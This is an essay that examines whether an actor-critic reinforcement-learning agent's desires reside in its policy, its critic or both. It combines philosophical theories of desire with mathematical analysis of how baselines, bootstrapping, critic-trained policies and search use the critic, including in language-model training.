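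The coin agent's critic falls between these cases. During training, its estimate picks out the current situation and helps make the agent seek or avoid that situation in future, which is one of the ways Butlin lists in which a feeling might motivate. Unlike the reward, the estimate results from processing the picture, but it affects behaviour just as late as the reward does, through a change to the weights. The policy is a weaker candidate for desire. Like the person at the junction, it can turn a picture into a move without any state in between that evaluates anything, although a large network could contain evaluative states that nobody designed.

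Some philosophers require less. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, takes pleasure to be a representation of adaptive value and holds that it can be unconscious, as with the gut's signals to the brain about sugar and fat. On his view, pleasure plays a part in decisions and in learning what to value. The critic of an agent that plans while it learns does both. One could object that nothing is adaptive for a program, which doesn't need coins to survive. Butlin answers a similar worry by pointing out that animals have feelings about events outside their bodies, such as those involved in reproduction, and that a non-living system could copy the processes behind these feelings.

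### Seeming good

A theory that may go back to Socrates holds that to want something is to think it good. In a more recent version, from Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, wanting something means that it appears good to you, much as a face in a crowd can look like someone you know. The closest thing to this in the coin agent is the critic's output, a numerical estimate of how good the current situation is.

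This theory has the odd consequence that if someone leaves a trained agent's critic running, the wall still appears good in some sense. No other theory gives the critic such a large role when its output has no effect. But it's hard to see to whom the wall appears good if that output never reaches any other part of the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a puzzle about rats, which want to get away from cats but don't seem to have any idea of goodness. If we loosen what counts as appearing good so that the value signals in a rat's brain qualify, the critic's output will probably qualify too.

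### Driving learning: Schroeder's common cause

Schroeder's theory makes learning essential to desire. He argues for it by treating desire as a natural kind, like gold. People recognized gold by its color and weight long before chemists found the atomic structure that explains these properties. Gold is whatever has that structure. Similarly, we recognize desire by its effects on action, feeling and thought. If one thing in the brain causes all of those effects, then that thing is desire, even if its basic function is one we would not have guessed.

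Schroeder thinks there is such a thing, the system of neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine from two small regions deep in the brain. Tan reviews the evidence. These neurons feed into the dorsal striatum, which helps select actions. Severe Parkinson's disease destroys them and can leave patients paralyzed, unable to get themselves moving by thinking about what would be best or right to do. Many drugs that cause pleasure act on the same system. Yet rats with severe damage to it still seem to enjoy sugar, so it is probably a cause of pleasure rather than pleasure itself.

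According to Schroeder, the system's own activity is to produce a learning signal. In an experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich, rats heard a tone and then received electrical stimulation in one of the two regions. The part of their brains that processes sound reorganized to pick up that tone better, but it did not do so when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there. So Schroeder identifies desires with whatever makes this system produce its signal, and treats action and pleasure as typical effects. Carolyn Morillo agreed with him about the common cause but took its activity to be pleasure, which led her to a pleasure-based theory from much of the same evidence.

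In the coin agent, the TD error comes closest to being a common cause, because it changes both networks during training. On this account, though, the brain's reward system also contributes to actions as they happen, which is why losing it can cause paralysis. If the programmers fixed the TD error at zero halfway through training, the coin agent would stop learning, but its character would go on running and jumping as well as before. So the TD error causes the agent's tendencies to act but plays no part in the acts themselves. After training there is no TD error, and the policy and the critic share only their history.

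An agent that plans and keeps learning is closer to Schroeder's picture, because its critic both helps choose each move and supplies part of the learning signal. Altering the critic would change what the agent does now and what it learns from doing it.

If the coin agent's tendencies to act and its reward learning have no common cause, the natural-kind method can lead to two different conclusions. One follows Paul Griffiths's account of emotion, which Pober describes. Griffiths thought that basic emotions such as anger come from one kind of mechanism and higher emotions from another. He concluded that "emotion" isn't a proper scientific term because it covers at least two kinds, as "jade" covers two different minerals. By the same reasoning, we should speak of the coin agent's tendencies to act and of its reward learning, and stop asking what it wants.

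Schroeder doesn't have to accept this. Chemists who learned what gold is by studying nuggets can look for it in seawater, where it isn't shiny or heavy. Similarly, humans and other animals may show us what desire is, and we can then ask whether an agent has the same thing. As Pober notes, its function defines the reward system, so it could exist in a computer. An agent in training has one, so it has desires. A trained agent with its learning switched off has no desires, however well it plays, and this seems to follow whether we look in the policy, the critic or both.

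### Received and expected reward

In Schroeder's theory, a desire is a lasting state rather than a burst of activity. In the version he developed with Nomy Arpaly, to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. Pober compares representing the wanted thing to flipping a light switch, and the learning signal to the light. The desire is the arrangement that makes the light come on if somebody flips the switch.

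The reward system tracks two quantities, the reward arriving now and the reward it predicts will arrive shortly. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, you want whatever the system treats as a reward on arrival, but Pober thinks you instead want whatever it predicts will be rewarding.

His example is Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party so as not to upset her host, and loves them. If wanting something means that your reward system would treat it as a reward when you got it, Marge apparently wanted frog legs all along. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that she had wanted tasty food all along and just didn't know frog legs were an example. That reply is reasonable for frog legs, but it makes our real desires rather remote from anything that motivates us.

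The difference also matters for addiction. There is evidence that addicts' reward systems consistently predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a distorted prediction that doesn't change the addict's desires, so they conclude that taking the drug doesn't come from those desires and that addicts are less responsible for it. On Pober's theory, desires are predictions of this kind, so this argument fails.

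The two theories locate the coin agent's desire in different places. The agent doesn't compute its own reward. A line of code in the game awards 10 points when the character touches the coin. If desire depends on what counts as a reward on arrival, the agent's desire lies largely in that line. The programmers could then change what the agent wants by rewriting the line to award points for standing still, without changing either network. For a while, the agent would "want" to stand still while running as hard as ever. On Pober's theory, desire depends on expected reward, which is roughly what the critic estimates. Rewriting the line therefore doesn't change what the agent wants until the critic has learned about the change, and an agent whose critic has come to value the end wall and ignore the coin wants the wall.

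Pober's theory therefore gives the clearest case for locating desire in the critic, but it needs some adjustment. It concerns things wanted for their own sake, and a critic's estimate doesn't distinguish these from things wanted for what they lead to. Suppose one situation brings 9.9 points immediately and then the level ends, while another brings nothing immediately and 10 points on the next step. With γ at 0.99, the critic values both at 9.9, even though an agent might want to be in the first for its own sake and in the second only for what comes next. Some designs learn a separate prediction of the immediate reward, and an agent of that kind would have a component for each kind of wanting.

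### Tan's argument for desires in machines

Tan applies Schroeder's theory to reinforcement learning. He argues that actor-critic agents can represent things as rewards, so they can plausibly have desires. His agent plays CartPole, a game in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The critic's reward estimates for the two possible moves, V₁ and V₂, feed directly into the actor's choice. The game then returns the actual reward r, and the critic corrects its estimate for the chosen move by the error δ = r − Vᵢ.

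Tan attributes the desires to the agent as a whole rather than to a part. He defines reward in terms of the learning signal, but the signal can't be the desire, because it disappears when things go as expected. The coin agent's TD error is zero when it takes a coin it fully expected, and it would be strange to say it had stopped wanting coins because it had learned exactly where they were. The tendency to produce the signal belongs mostly to the critic, which in Tan's description receives the feedback and has the expectations to compare it with. The critic's estimates also guide each choice of move, so in this agent the critic is a common cause of action and learning. Tan's argument therefore gives good support to the view that the critic realizes the agent's desires by itself.

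The coin agent doesn't choose actions by its value estimates, so Tan's argument applies more easily to agents that do, such as deep Q-networks. His formula also leaves out the value of the next state. In the usual version of CartPole, each step earns one point as long as the pole stays up, so the estimates for both moves would settle near 1 until the pole was about to fall, and the formula wouldn't favor the move that keeps the pole up longer. The missing term is easy to add, but giving the coin agent a direct route from critic to action would make it a different kind of agent.

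### Learned values as desires

Some AI safety researchers identify an agent's desires with its learned values, the estimates of future reward that the critic assigns to the things the agent can represent. They mostly have planning agents in mind, and by "desire" they mean roughly whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it could do either.

Learning fits these values to reward by crediting whatever the agent was representing when the reward came, such as food or a friend's approval. The agent therefore doesn't necessarily want reward. It would want the reward signal itself only if its world model included that signal and some of the credit went to it.

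*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) also separates reward from what we want. When we see how far away something is, signals from the retina are our evidence about the distance, but our representation of distance isn't about the retina. De Font-Reaulx thinks that reward signals in animals similarly serve as evidence about how valuable things are. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, although she has received no new reward or punishment. On this view, the state that guides her behavior is a representation of value, and reward signals are only one of the things that can change it. In standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward that the agent learns from also defines what it is supposed to maximize.

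The main objection to identifying desires with learned values is that a critic's estimates often serve only to guide the policy's training. In the pit example, the agent landed on a platform with an estimated value of 7.0, which made jumping more likely. Once the agent clears the pit every time, the estimate for the edge settles at 0.99 × 7.0, or 6.93, and jumping no longer produces any TD error. The platform's high estimate helped the agent learn to jump, but it would be odd to say that the agent wants platforms.

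Heroin is a more vivid example, because it would strongly excite almost anyone's reward system, yet most people who have never tried it don't want it. Their reluctance seems to lie in what they have learned to do and avoid, not in their reward system. This is a bigger problem for Arpaly and Schroeder's theory than for a theory based on learned estimates, because before someone tries heroin, their critic has no high estimate for it. Defenders of learned values can also reply that when such people consider taking heroin, they predict addiction and withdrawal, to which the critic gives a very low value. That reply works for decisions people think through, but not for habits, which involve no prediction, or for the coin agent, which has no means of predicting.

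### Enough of the roles together

On holistic theories, having a desire means having enough of the features on a list, rather than any particular one. The list includes acting, being pleased, thinking something good and attending to reasons for it. *What desires are, and are not* (2017) defends a version of this view against Arpaly and Schroeder. It lists criteria that are together sufficient for a typical desire, though no single one is necessary or sufficient.

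Holistic theories fit the distributed view most naturally, since during training the coin agent's policy and critic each supply some of the features of desire. It is unclear whether these are enough, and a holistic theorist would probably call the coin agent a borderline case. After training, the agent has fewer of these features, so the case for saying that it wants something is weaker, but the policy may still be enough.

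A holistic theory can also avoid identifying desires with particular internal states. Functionalists such as Lewis look for an internal state that has enough of the listed effects. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson instead hold that desires are states of the whole organism, and that it has them because its behavior makes most sense if we describe it as wanting things. An interpretationist would watch the coin agent run past the coin and ask which description best fits its behavior, without examining its components. If the critic and the policy disagreed, only the policy's side would show in the behavior, so on this view the agent would want what it went after.

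The choice of theory affects both whether an agent wants something and how strongly. At the edge of the pit, before learning, the policy gives jumping and waiting a probability of 50% each. The critic estimates 7.0 points for the far side, and falling into the pit brings nothing. The agent is indifferent to jumping if strength is measured by the policy's probabilities, but it cares a great deal about crossing safely if strength is measured by the critic's estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions averaging the different signs of strength as one option for human desires, but there is no obvious way to average a probability and a forecast of points.

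### What the desire is about

A desire has to be for something. In a planning agent, the world model is the part that represents coins and walls and how to get to them. Without it, the critic has nothing to evaluate. That is a reason to count the world model as part of what realizes the desire.

The usual division between belief and desire is a reason not to count an agent's world model among its desires. Elizabeth Anscombe's idea, which philosophers now call direction of fit, is that a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If a world model predicts that a coin is on the right and it turns out to be on the left, the model is wrong, and learning changes it. This makes the model a store of beliefs. If its predictions change, the agent takes a new route to the same goal, just as someone who finds no tea at home goes to the shop and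 still wants tea.

Both arguments seem right, because one concerns a world model's predictions and the other concerns the representations that make up those predictions. The predictions are beliefs. The representations serve both belief and desire, just as the word "coin" appears in both "the coin is on the left" and "get the coin". So a representation of the coin is one part of the total realizer of wanting the coin, but the critic's estimate makes the coin something the agent pursues. Someone who thinks the critic is the core realizer can accept this. The coin agent has no world model, and whatever represents coins in it lies inside the policy and the critic.

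Direction of fit also makes the critic hard to classify. Its estimates are forecasts of future reward, and learning corrects them when they are wrong, so by this test they are beliefs. When a critic guides a planning agent, its estimates also have the other direction of fit, because the agent changes the world to get what the critic rates highly. Philosophers call a state with both directions of fit a "besire" and disagree about whether any exist. The critic of a planning agent may be a clear example. The coin agent's critic does not directly guide the agent's moves, so it looks more like plain belief, while the agent's policy makes no forecasts and looks more like a set of instructions.

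This leaves open why a state is about the coin and not about the wall beside it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Fred Dretske's account, on which learning determines what a state represents. Suppose a bird's visual system has a state that occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at the pellets, finds them good to eat, and learns to peck when it is in that state. The state comes to represent red pellets because its occurring with them is part of the reason the bird learned to peck. Millikan, David Papineau and Nicholas Shea have developed theories of representation that also draw on a history of learning or natural selection.

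Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak for agency, because a program that learns to label photographs meets them and has no goals. He adds the condition that an agent must do things because they lead to later success, which reinforcement learning teaches it to do. The coin agent jumps over pits that have no reward in them, so it qualifies. On this approach, the agent has a goal because of how learning shaped the whole system, and we don't need to find a component that contains the goal.

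Dretske's account gives no clear answer for the coin agent. Suppose a state inside its policy occurs when the right-hand end of a level comes into view. In training, that state correlated perfectly with both the wall and the coin, and both correlations help to explain why the agent learned to run there. Dretske also held that what an agent wants determines what drives its reward learning, which favors the coin, since only the coin earned points. We could then say that the agent wants the coin and that its internal state misrepresents the end wall as the place where the coin is. If so, it would run past a coin in the middle of the level because of a mistaken belief, not a different desire.

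Settling the matter by history in this way faces a serious objection. Suppose two training runs have the same starting weights and the same random numbers, but touching the coin earns 10 points in one and touching the wall earns 10 points in the other. In both runs, the character always touches the coin and the wall on the same step, so the rewards and updates are the same and the two agents end up with identical weights. If past reward fixes what they want, one wants the coin and the other wants the wall. Yet they will do the same thing in every level, as long as they learn nothing further.

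Some philosophers will accept that result, since they think that what a state means can depend on its past. But a desire of this kind can't help us predict what a trained agent will do when the coin moves. To predict that, we need to know which features of the picture its components now respond to, which depends on the weights. If learning resumes, the history matters again, because the two games will reward different things once the coin and the wall are apart.

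The table shows where each role leads in the coin agent and in an agent that plans with a critic.

| Role that makes a state a desire | Coin agent in training | Coin agent after training | Planning agent with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the agent to act | Policy | Policy | Critic, with the world model as belief |
| Pleasure in what one imagines | None, since it can't imagine | None | Critic and world model together, if the agent feels anything |
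| Making things seem good | Critic | Critic, if it still runs | Critic |
| Being a reward on arrival | Mostly the game's rule for awarding points | None | The rule for awarding points, while learning continues |
| Expecting reward | Critic | None, unless an idle critic counts | Critic |
| Enough of these roles together | Policy and critic | Policy, if one role is enough | Mostly the critic |

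## Mathematical analysis: when the critic affects what the agent does

Two agents can have identical policies and identical critics and still behave differently, because designs differ in how they use the critic. Some use it only to make training steadier. Others rely on its forecasts during training, or push the policy in whatever direction raises its estimates. Some agents also consult the critic before every move. We can tell from each algorithm how far the agent's moves depend on the critic.

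Two tests show the differences clearly. In the deletion test, we remove the critic after training and check whether the agent behaves differently. In the swap test, we replace the critic with another, during or after training, and check whether the agent heads for something else.

I will use one invented example for all the designs. The coin agent was trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, but now the coin is on the left. The character can step left or right, and the policy steps right with a probability of 0.95. The critic assigns a value of 0.9 to the next state on the left, 0.2 to the one on the right and 0.5 to the present state. The discount γ is 0.9, the coin is worth 1 point, and neither step earns an immediate reward. So the policy favors the old direction, while the critic assigns a higher value to the state on the coin's side. Experiments would be needed to find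 out how often trained policies and critics disagree in this way.

### Where the policy update comes from

The update in the pit example multiplied a learning signal by ∇ log π(a|s). This form comes from a short calculation that does not involve the critic.

Let J be the total reward that a policy with weights θ earns on average, leaving out the discount for simplicity. The policy can produce many different episodes. Call one of them τ, its probability P(τ) and its total reward R(τ). Then J is the sum over all possible episodes:

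J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

Changing θ doesn't change the reward of any given episode, only how likely the episode is. And the change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇ log P(τ)

The probability of an episode is a long product. It contains the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the game's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms that belong to the game don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms remain:

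∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here E is the average over episodes that the policy produces, and the sum runs over the steps of an episode. The agent therefore doesn't need to know how the game works. It plays some episodes and makes the actions in each one more likely in proportion to the reward.

One simplification remains. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so those rewards add noise to the signal and nothing else. We can replace R(τ) with Gₜ, the return from step t onwards, without changing the average:

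∇J = E[ Σ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

This is the policy gradient, and a program can learn from it with no critic at all.

### The critic as a baseline

The plain return is very noisy. If every return in a game is positive, each action becomes more likely whenever the agent tries it, and the agent comes to favor the better actions only because they gain more on average. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s), which depends on the state but not on the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this changes the question from "how good was the outcome?" to how good it was compared with what one would expect from that state. The baseline is usually the critic's estimate, V(s).

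*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a one-line proof that the subtraction doesn't affect the average update. In any state s, the baseline contributes

Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over the possible actions. The first step uses the fact that ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, whatever the weights are, so the sum of their changes is zero. The critic drops out.

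To check this in the invented case, suppose that stepping left really leads to a return of 0.81 and stepping right to 0.18. The policy keeps a score for each move, as in the pit example. With these probabilities, the score for right changes by 0.05 times the signal when the agent goes right, and by −0.95 times the signal when it goes left. Each change is also multiplied by the step size.

- Without a baseline, going right raises the score for right by 0.009 and going left lowers it by 0.770. Weighted by how often each happens, the average change is −0.030.
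- With the critic's 0.5 as the baseline, the signals are −0.32 for right and 0.31 for left. Going right lowers the score by 0.016 and going left lowers it by 0.295. The average change is again −0.030.

The variance of the update falls to about an eighth of what it was. A useless critic that put out 100 for every state would also give an average of −0.030, but the updates would be so noisy that the agent might never learn anything. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that such an estimate introduces no bias, however inaccurate the critic.

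So if we swap the critic during training, the average update stays the same. Deleting it after training has no effect on the agent's moves. In this design, the critic affects how quickly and reliably the agent learns, but not what it learns to pursue.

That conclusion holds for the average update to a fixed policy, but a real run makes many updates from limited samples, and noise can send two runs in different directions. Common implementations also break the exact cancellation. PPO stops pushing an action's probability once it has moved far enough in the direction the signal favors, and the baseline helps determine whether the signal is positive or negative. Many programs also normalize the signals in each batch. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out that subtracting the batch's average can turn a small positive signal negative, so the agent learns to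 avoid something that went slightly better than expected.

The policy and critic may also share layers. The critic's training errors then change layers that the policy uses, and deleting the critic's output afterwards doesn't undo those changes. Designers can prevent this by blocking the errors from reaching those layers. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2026), the critic reads the policy's internal summary of what has happened so far, but its errors never alter the layers that produce that summary.

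### The critic as a source of forecasts

An agent that learns from the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), can update before the episode ends because it uses the critic's estimate, V(s′), in place of the actual return from s′. This is called bootstrapping.

The critic now appears twice, as V(s) and V(s′). V(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels as before. V(s′) doesn't cancel, because left and right lead to different next states. In the invented example, the TD errors are 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 for left and 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32 for right. They match the signals above only because the critic's forecasts are accurate in this example.

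If we replace the critic with one that gives 0.2 to the state on the left and 0.9 to the state on the right, the TD errors become −0.32 for left and 0.31 for right, and the average update raises the score for right by 0.030. Training then makes the agent even more likely to go right, although the coin is on the left. If the critic were only a baseline, replacing it would not change the average update.

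Reward eventually corrects a critic like this, but only where the agent goes. An agent that steps left one time in 20 gets few chances to correct its critic's errors about the left.

Schulman and colleagues note that the TD error gives an unbiased update only if the critic's estimates are exactly right for the current policy. They consider bias worse than noise because more samples remove noise, while biased updates can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples. *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes actor-critic training as gradient ascent in slightly wrong directions, with an error that depends on how much the critic is trained between policy updates. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (2021) derives the error exactly. In one version of the algorithm, it equals the rate at which the critic's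 average TD error changes with the policy's weights, where the average is over the situations the policy visits.

Most programs choose something between a baseline and full bootstrapping. The method of Schulman and colleagues adds up the TD errors of successive steps, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that makes later ones count less:

A = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

If λ is 0, only the first TD error is left. If λ is 1, each forecast that one TD error adds is subtracted by the next, so the signal is the actual return minus the critic's initial estimate, V(s), which serves as a baseline. Between 0 and 1, λ determines how much of the signal comes from actual rewards and how much from the critic. For example, suppose the agent reaches a coin worth 1 point in 15 steps, with γ at 0.99. The coin contributes 0.86 to the signal if λ is 1 but only about 0.40 if λ is 0.95, and the rest has to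 come from the critic's estimates along the way.

Training runs show these errors entering the update. Qi and colleagues trained a language model on 1,460 math problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a sound method should teach it to solve nearly all of them. With a modified version of PPO, training was stable when λ was 1 but unstable when λ was 0.99, and in the unstable case the critic gave values outside 0 to 1, the range of what an answer could earn. They also found that a critic can look accurate when it isn't. When they trained the critic on targets that included its own earlier forecasts, it soon matched those targets almost perfectly, but the policy's training remained unstable.

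*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors directly in small control tasks, using an estimate of the true policy gradient from about two million episodes. It compared PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead uses the average reward from several attempts at the same task as its baseline. In a simulated running task, every version of PPO that bootstrapped produced gradient estimates less aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's, and the versions that relied most on their critics lost more accuracy as training went on. PPO's estimates were usually less noisy, which helped when each update used few episodes, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when there were many. A version of PPO that used its critic only as a baseline scored within 0.004 of one that bootstrapped lightly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

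Deleting or swapping the critic after training also doesn't change what the agent does unless training resumes. But what the critic got right or wrong during training shaped the policy's weights, so the critic helped determine what the agent pursues, even though the agent no longer uses it.

### Training the policy through the critic

Some algorithms go further and train the policy only to raise the critic's estimate. This is common in robotics, where an action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the torque at each joint. The critic here estimates Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Since Q changes smoothly with a, one can calculate which small change in the action would raise it, and then which change in the policy's weights would produce that change in the action. The deterministic policy gradient does both in one step:

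θ ← θ + α ∇ₐQ(s,a) ∇π(s)

Here π(s) is the single action that the policy takes in state s, α is the step size, ∇ₐ is the direction in which to change the action, and the last ∇ is taken with respect to the policy's weights. Reward doesn't appear in this formula. It trains the critic and affects the policy only through the critic.

Soft actor-critic works similarly but adds a bonus for varied actions. With a fixed critic and a choice between two moves, its policy would converge to probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where T sets the weight of that bonus. In the invented case, the critic's estimates imply a Q of 0.81 for left and 0.18 for right. If T is 0.1, the policy would go left 99.8% of the time. With the swapped critic, it would go right 99.8% of the time, wherever the coin was.

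*Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2008) concludes that, in this kind of setup, fully training an ideal policy while the critic stays fixed gives the same result as having no policy and always choosing the action the critic rates highest. On this account, the policy is redundant, a stored copy of the critic's rankings that saves the agent from searching for the best action each time.

Among the training methods, this design is therefore the strongest case for locating desire in the critic. Yet the agent still behaves the same in the deletion test, because the policy works without the critic. The equivalence also holds only where the policy has trained fully, so policy and critic can disagree after a distribution shift even if the policy learned only from the critic. Suppose the critic ranked going right highest in every training level, and the policy learned to go right. If the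 coin is then moved to the left, the critic may give high estimates to going left while the policy keeps going right, because it hasn't been trained on such levels.

### Consulting the critic before each move

A planning agent uses its critic while it acts. In the invented case, an agent that looks one step ahead with its world model compares the critic's discounted estimates, 0.81 for left and 0.18 for right, and goes left.

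AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, mastered chess and Go with a search that uses the policy as well. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, adapted the same kind of search to language models. The search runs many short simulations from the present state, and each one picks the move with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c π(a|s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s) counts the visits to the present state, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried move a, and c is a constant. In this version, Q starts as the critic's estimate for the present state and becomes an average of the estimates for the states that the move leads to. The second term initially gives a larger bonus to moves that the policy favors, but this bonus shrinks as the search tries them more often. The agent then chooses its real move based on how many simulations tried each one.

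The result in the invented case depends on how long the search runs. Let c be 1, and suppose that looking further ahead doesn't change the critic's estimates. The first four simulations all go right, because the policy's 0.95 outweighs the critic's low estimate. The fifth goes left and finds the 0.81, and the next few also go left. After nine simulations, left leads five to four, and of the first 100, about 85 go left. So an agent that stops after four simulations goes right, while one with the same policy, critic and world model that runs 100 most likely goes left.

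Liu and colleagues give real examples of the same policy acting with and without its critic. They used language models trained by PPO, in which each action is to add a token (a word or piece of a word) to the text. Searching with the critic required no learned world model, since the state after each action is just the old text plus the new token. In one task, the model had to continue a gloomy sentence in a positive way. One prompt began "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", and the policy's most likely next word was "bad". After a search with the critic, the most likely next word was "person", and the continuation was positive.

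The search raised the share of successful continuations by 34 percentage points when the target was positive text and by 26 when it was negative. It cut toxicity by 34% in a task about avoiding toxic text. The gain was much smaller for chatbots trained to be helpful and harmless, whose win rate rose by 5 points. On the sentiment task, consulting the critic token by token greatly increased success, while having it pick the best of 50 finished continuations made little or no difference.

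Deleting the critic therefore changes what this kind of agent does, and swapping it for another can immediately change the agent's behavior. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design that makes the swap especially simple. One network, trained only to imitate recorded behavior, proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one that the critic ranks highest. Researchers can then use different critics to rank the same proposals. Only the ranking affects the choice, so doubling all of a critic's positive estimates would not change the agent's actions. During training, however, the size of the estimates matters because it sets the size of the updates.

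### What happens in language models

Most current reinforcement learning on language models uses no critic. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. A language model can easily attempt the same prompt many times, so the average reward of those attempts makes a good baseline, and a critic is typically another full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO.

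Where developers do train a critic, often as a value head (an extra output layer on a language model), they use it as a baseline with some bootstrapping. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, which developers used in training the open model GLM-5.2. In the reported experiments, λ rises with the length of the response. By Wei and colleagues' formula for this scheme, the chosen setting leaves a weight of at least 0.51 on the actual outcome, even for the first token of a long response, so the critic's forecasts can supply up to about half of the signal there and less later on. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with a running average of each prompt's last eight rewards, the model still learned reasonably well, but it fell well short of the version with a critic.

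*EVPO* (2026) shows that when the reward comes only at the end and γ and λ are both 1, PPO's training signal is exactly the final return minus the critic's estimate, so the critic is only a baseline. Yang and colleagues found no examples of language models trained in the style of soft actor-critic. Calculating gradients through a large critic takes too much compute, and existing versions of soft actor-critic for discrete actions assume far fewer options than the 32,000 to 150,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary.

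After training, developers normally keep only the policy. Liu and colleagues observed in 2023 that most developers either didn't save the critic or didn't release it, and Qi and colleagues still treat discarding it as routine in 2026. A model released without its critic is like the coin agent after training.

Because the critic isn't needed after training, Qi and colleagues can give it information that the policy never gets, such as the correct answer to a math problem. They found that this sped up learning but increased the risk of overfitting when the set of problems was small. This critic is rather like the piano teacher in the earlier comparison, because it evaluates the policy's attempts using information the policy lacks. It could not evaluate them the same way when a user asks a question with no known answer.

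### One pair of networks, three behaviors

In the invented case, an agent that acts from its policy alone goes right 19 times out of 20, while an agent that looks one step ahead with the critic goes left. If the policy acts alone but learning stays on, the agent gradually shifts from right toward left. The TD errors are 0.31 for left and −0.32 for right, so the expected update lowers the score for right by about 0.030 times the step size and raises the score for left by the same amount. With a step size of 0.4, as in the pit example, the two moves would become equally likely after about 50 updates, provided the critic's estimates for the neighboring states stayed the same. The critic's estimate for the present state would at first fall toward 0.21, because the agent mostly goes right. This wouldn't change the average update, because that estimate acts as a baseline.

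| Use of the critic | Delete it after training | Swap it after training | Swap it during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No change | No change | Same average update, with more or less noise |
| Bootstrapping | No change | No change | Policy shifts toward what the new critic rates highly, more so if λ is low |
| Policy trained through the critic | No change | No change | Policy follows the new critic |
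| Search before each move | Agent falls back on its policy | Agent can change course at once | Agent can change course at once, and its policy follows if it learns from the search |

If an agent's desires are supposed to explain where it goes, then no one component realizes desire in every design, though a single component could still do so within one design. The policy is the better candidate in a trained coin agent or a released language model, and the critic is the better candidate in an agent that always makes the move with the highest estimate. An agent that is still learning goes where its policy takes it now and, with enough bootstrapping, will later go where its critic's estimates point.

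### Does this locate desire, or only the causes of action?

A defender of the critic can reply that these tests show what the agent's actions depend on, not where its desires are. If an accident cuts the nerves to Nora's legs, she stops walking to the shop, but nobody would conclude that her desire for tea was in those nerves. Perhaps the policy plays the same role in the coin agent as nerves and muscles do in Nora.

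This objection to the deletion test is right, because removing a part can stop an action even if the part had nothing to do with the action's purpose. But the objection also weakens the case for locating a trained agent's desire in its policy, since the strongest reason for doing so was that the policy produces all of the agent's moves.

The swap test is harder to dismiss. If surgeons gave Nora new nerves, she would go back to walking to the shop for tea. If we give a searching agent a new critic, it may head somewhere else, and it can navigate as well as before because its world model hasn't changed. A part that determines what the agent pursues seems much closer to a desire than one that only carries out the movement.

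Even so, one swap in one level proves little, since a new world model can also make the agent go the other way. We would have to try many layouts to tell the cases apart. An agent with a new world model would look for the same thing in different places, while an agent with a new critic would go after a different thing wherever it was.

The swap test is less informative for the trained coin agent, because a single network holds both the aim and the skill. Another policy might go after something else, but it might also be worse at jumping over pits. The test shows that the agent's aim depends on something in the policy, but not which part.

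Someone who locates desire in the critic can still insist that desire has to do with learning or expected reward and needn't affect action. On Pober's theory, the agent in the invented case wants to go left while it runs right. No calculation can refute this view, because the dispute is about what "desire" means, but the view has awkward consequences. A desire that lies in an unused critic doesn't help us predict anything the trained agent does. A model trained by GRPO never had a critic, so on this view it never wanted anything, even if it performs just as well on the same tasks as a model trained with one. Wei and colleagues found that in tasks where a language model operates a computer by typing commands, the two methods finished within 0.6 points of each other once each update used 2,048 attempts. It would be odd if only one of those models had desires just because their trainers reduced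 noise in different ways.

When the critic serves only as a baseline, developers could replace it halfway through training with one that gives its highest estimates to states far from the coin, and the average update would stay the same. If the critic realized the agent's desires, this replacement would suddenly make the agent want to be far from the coin, even though training would still teach it to reach the coin.

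These difficulties don't affect the critic of an agent that always makes the move with the highest estimate, because the critic's estimates explain where that agent goes. They also don't clearly favor a single component in AlphaZero-style search, which adds a term from the policy to a term from the critic. In the invented case, neither network alone determines whether the agent goes left or right. The number of simulations also helps determine this, and it is a setting the programmers choose, not a component that could have desires.

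## Drug and lesion experiments in animals: wanting without liking

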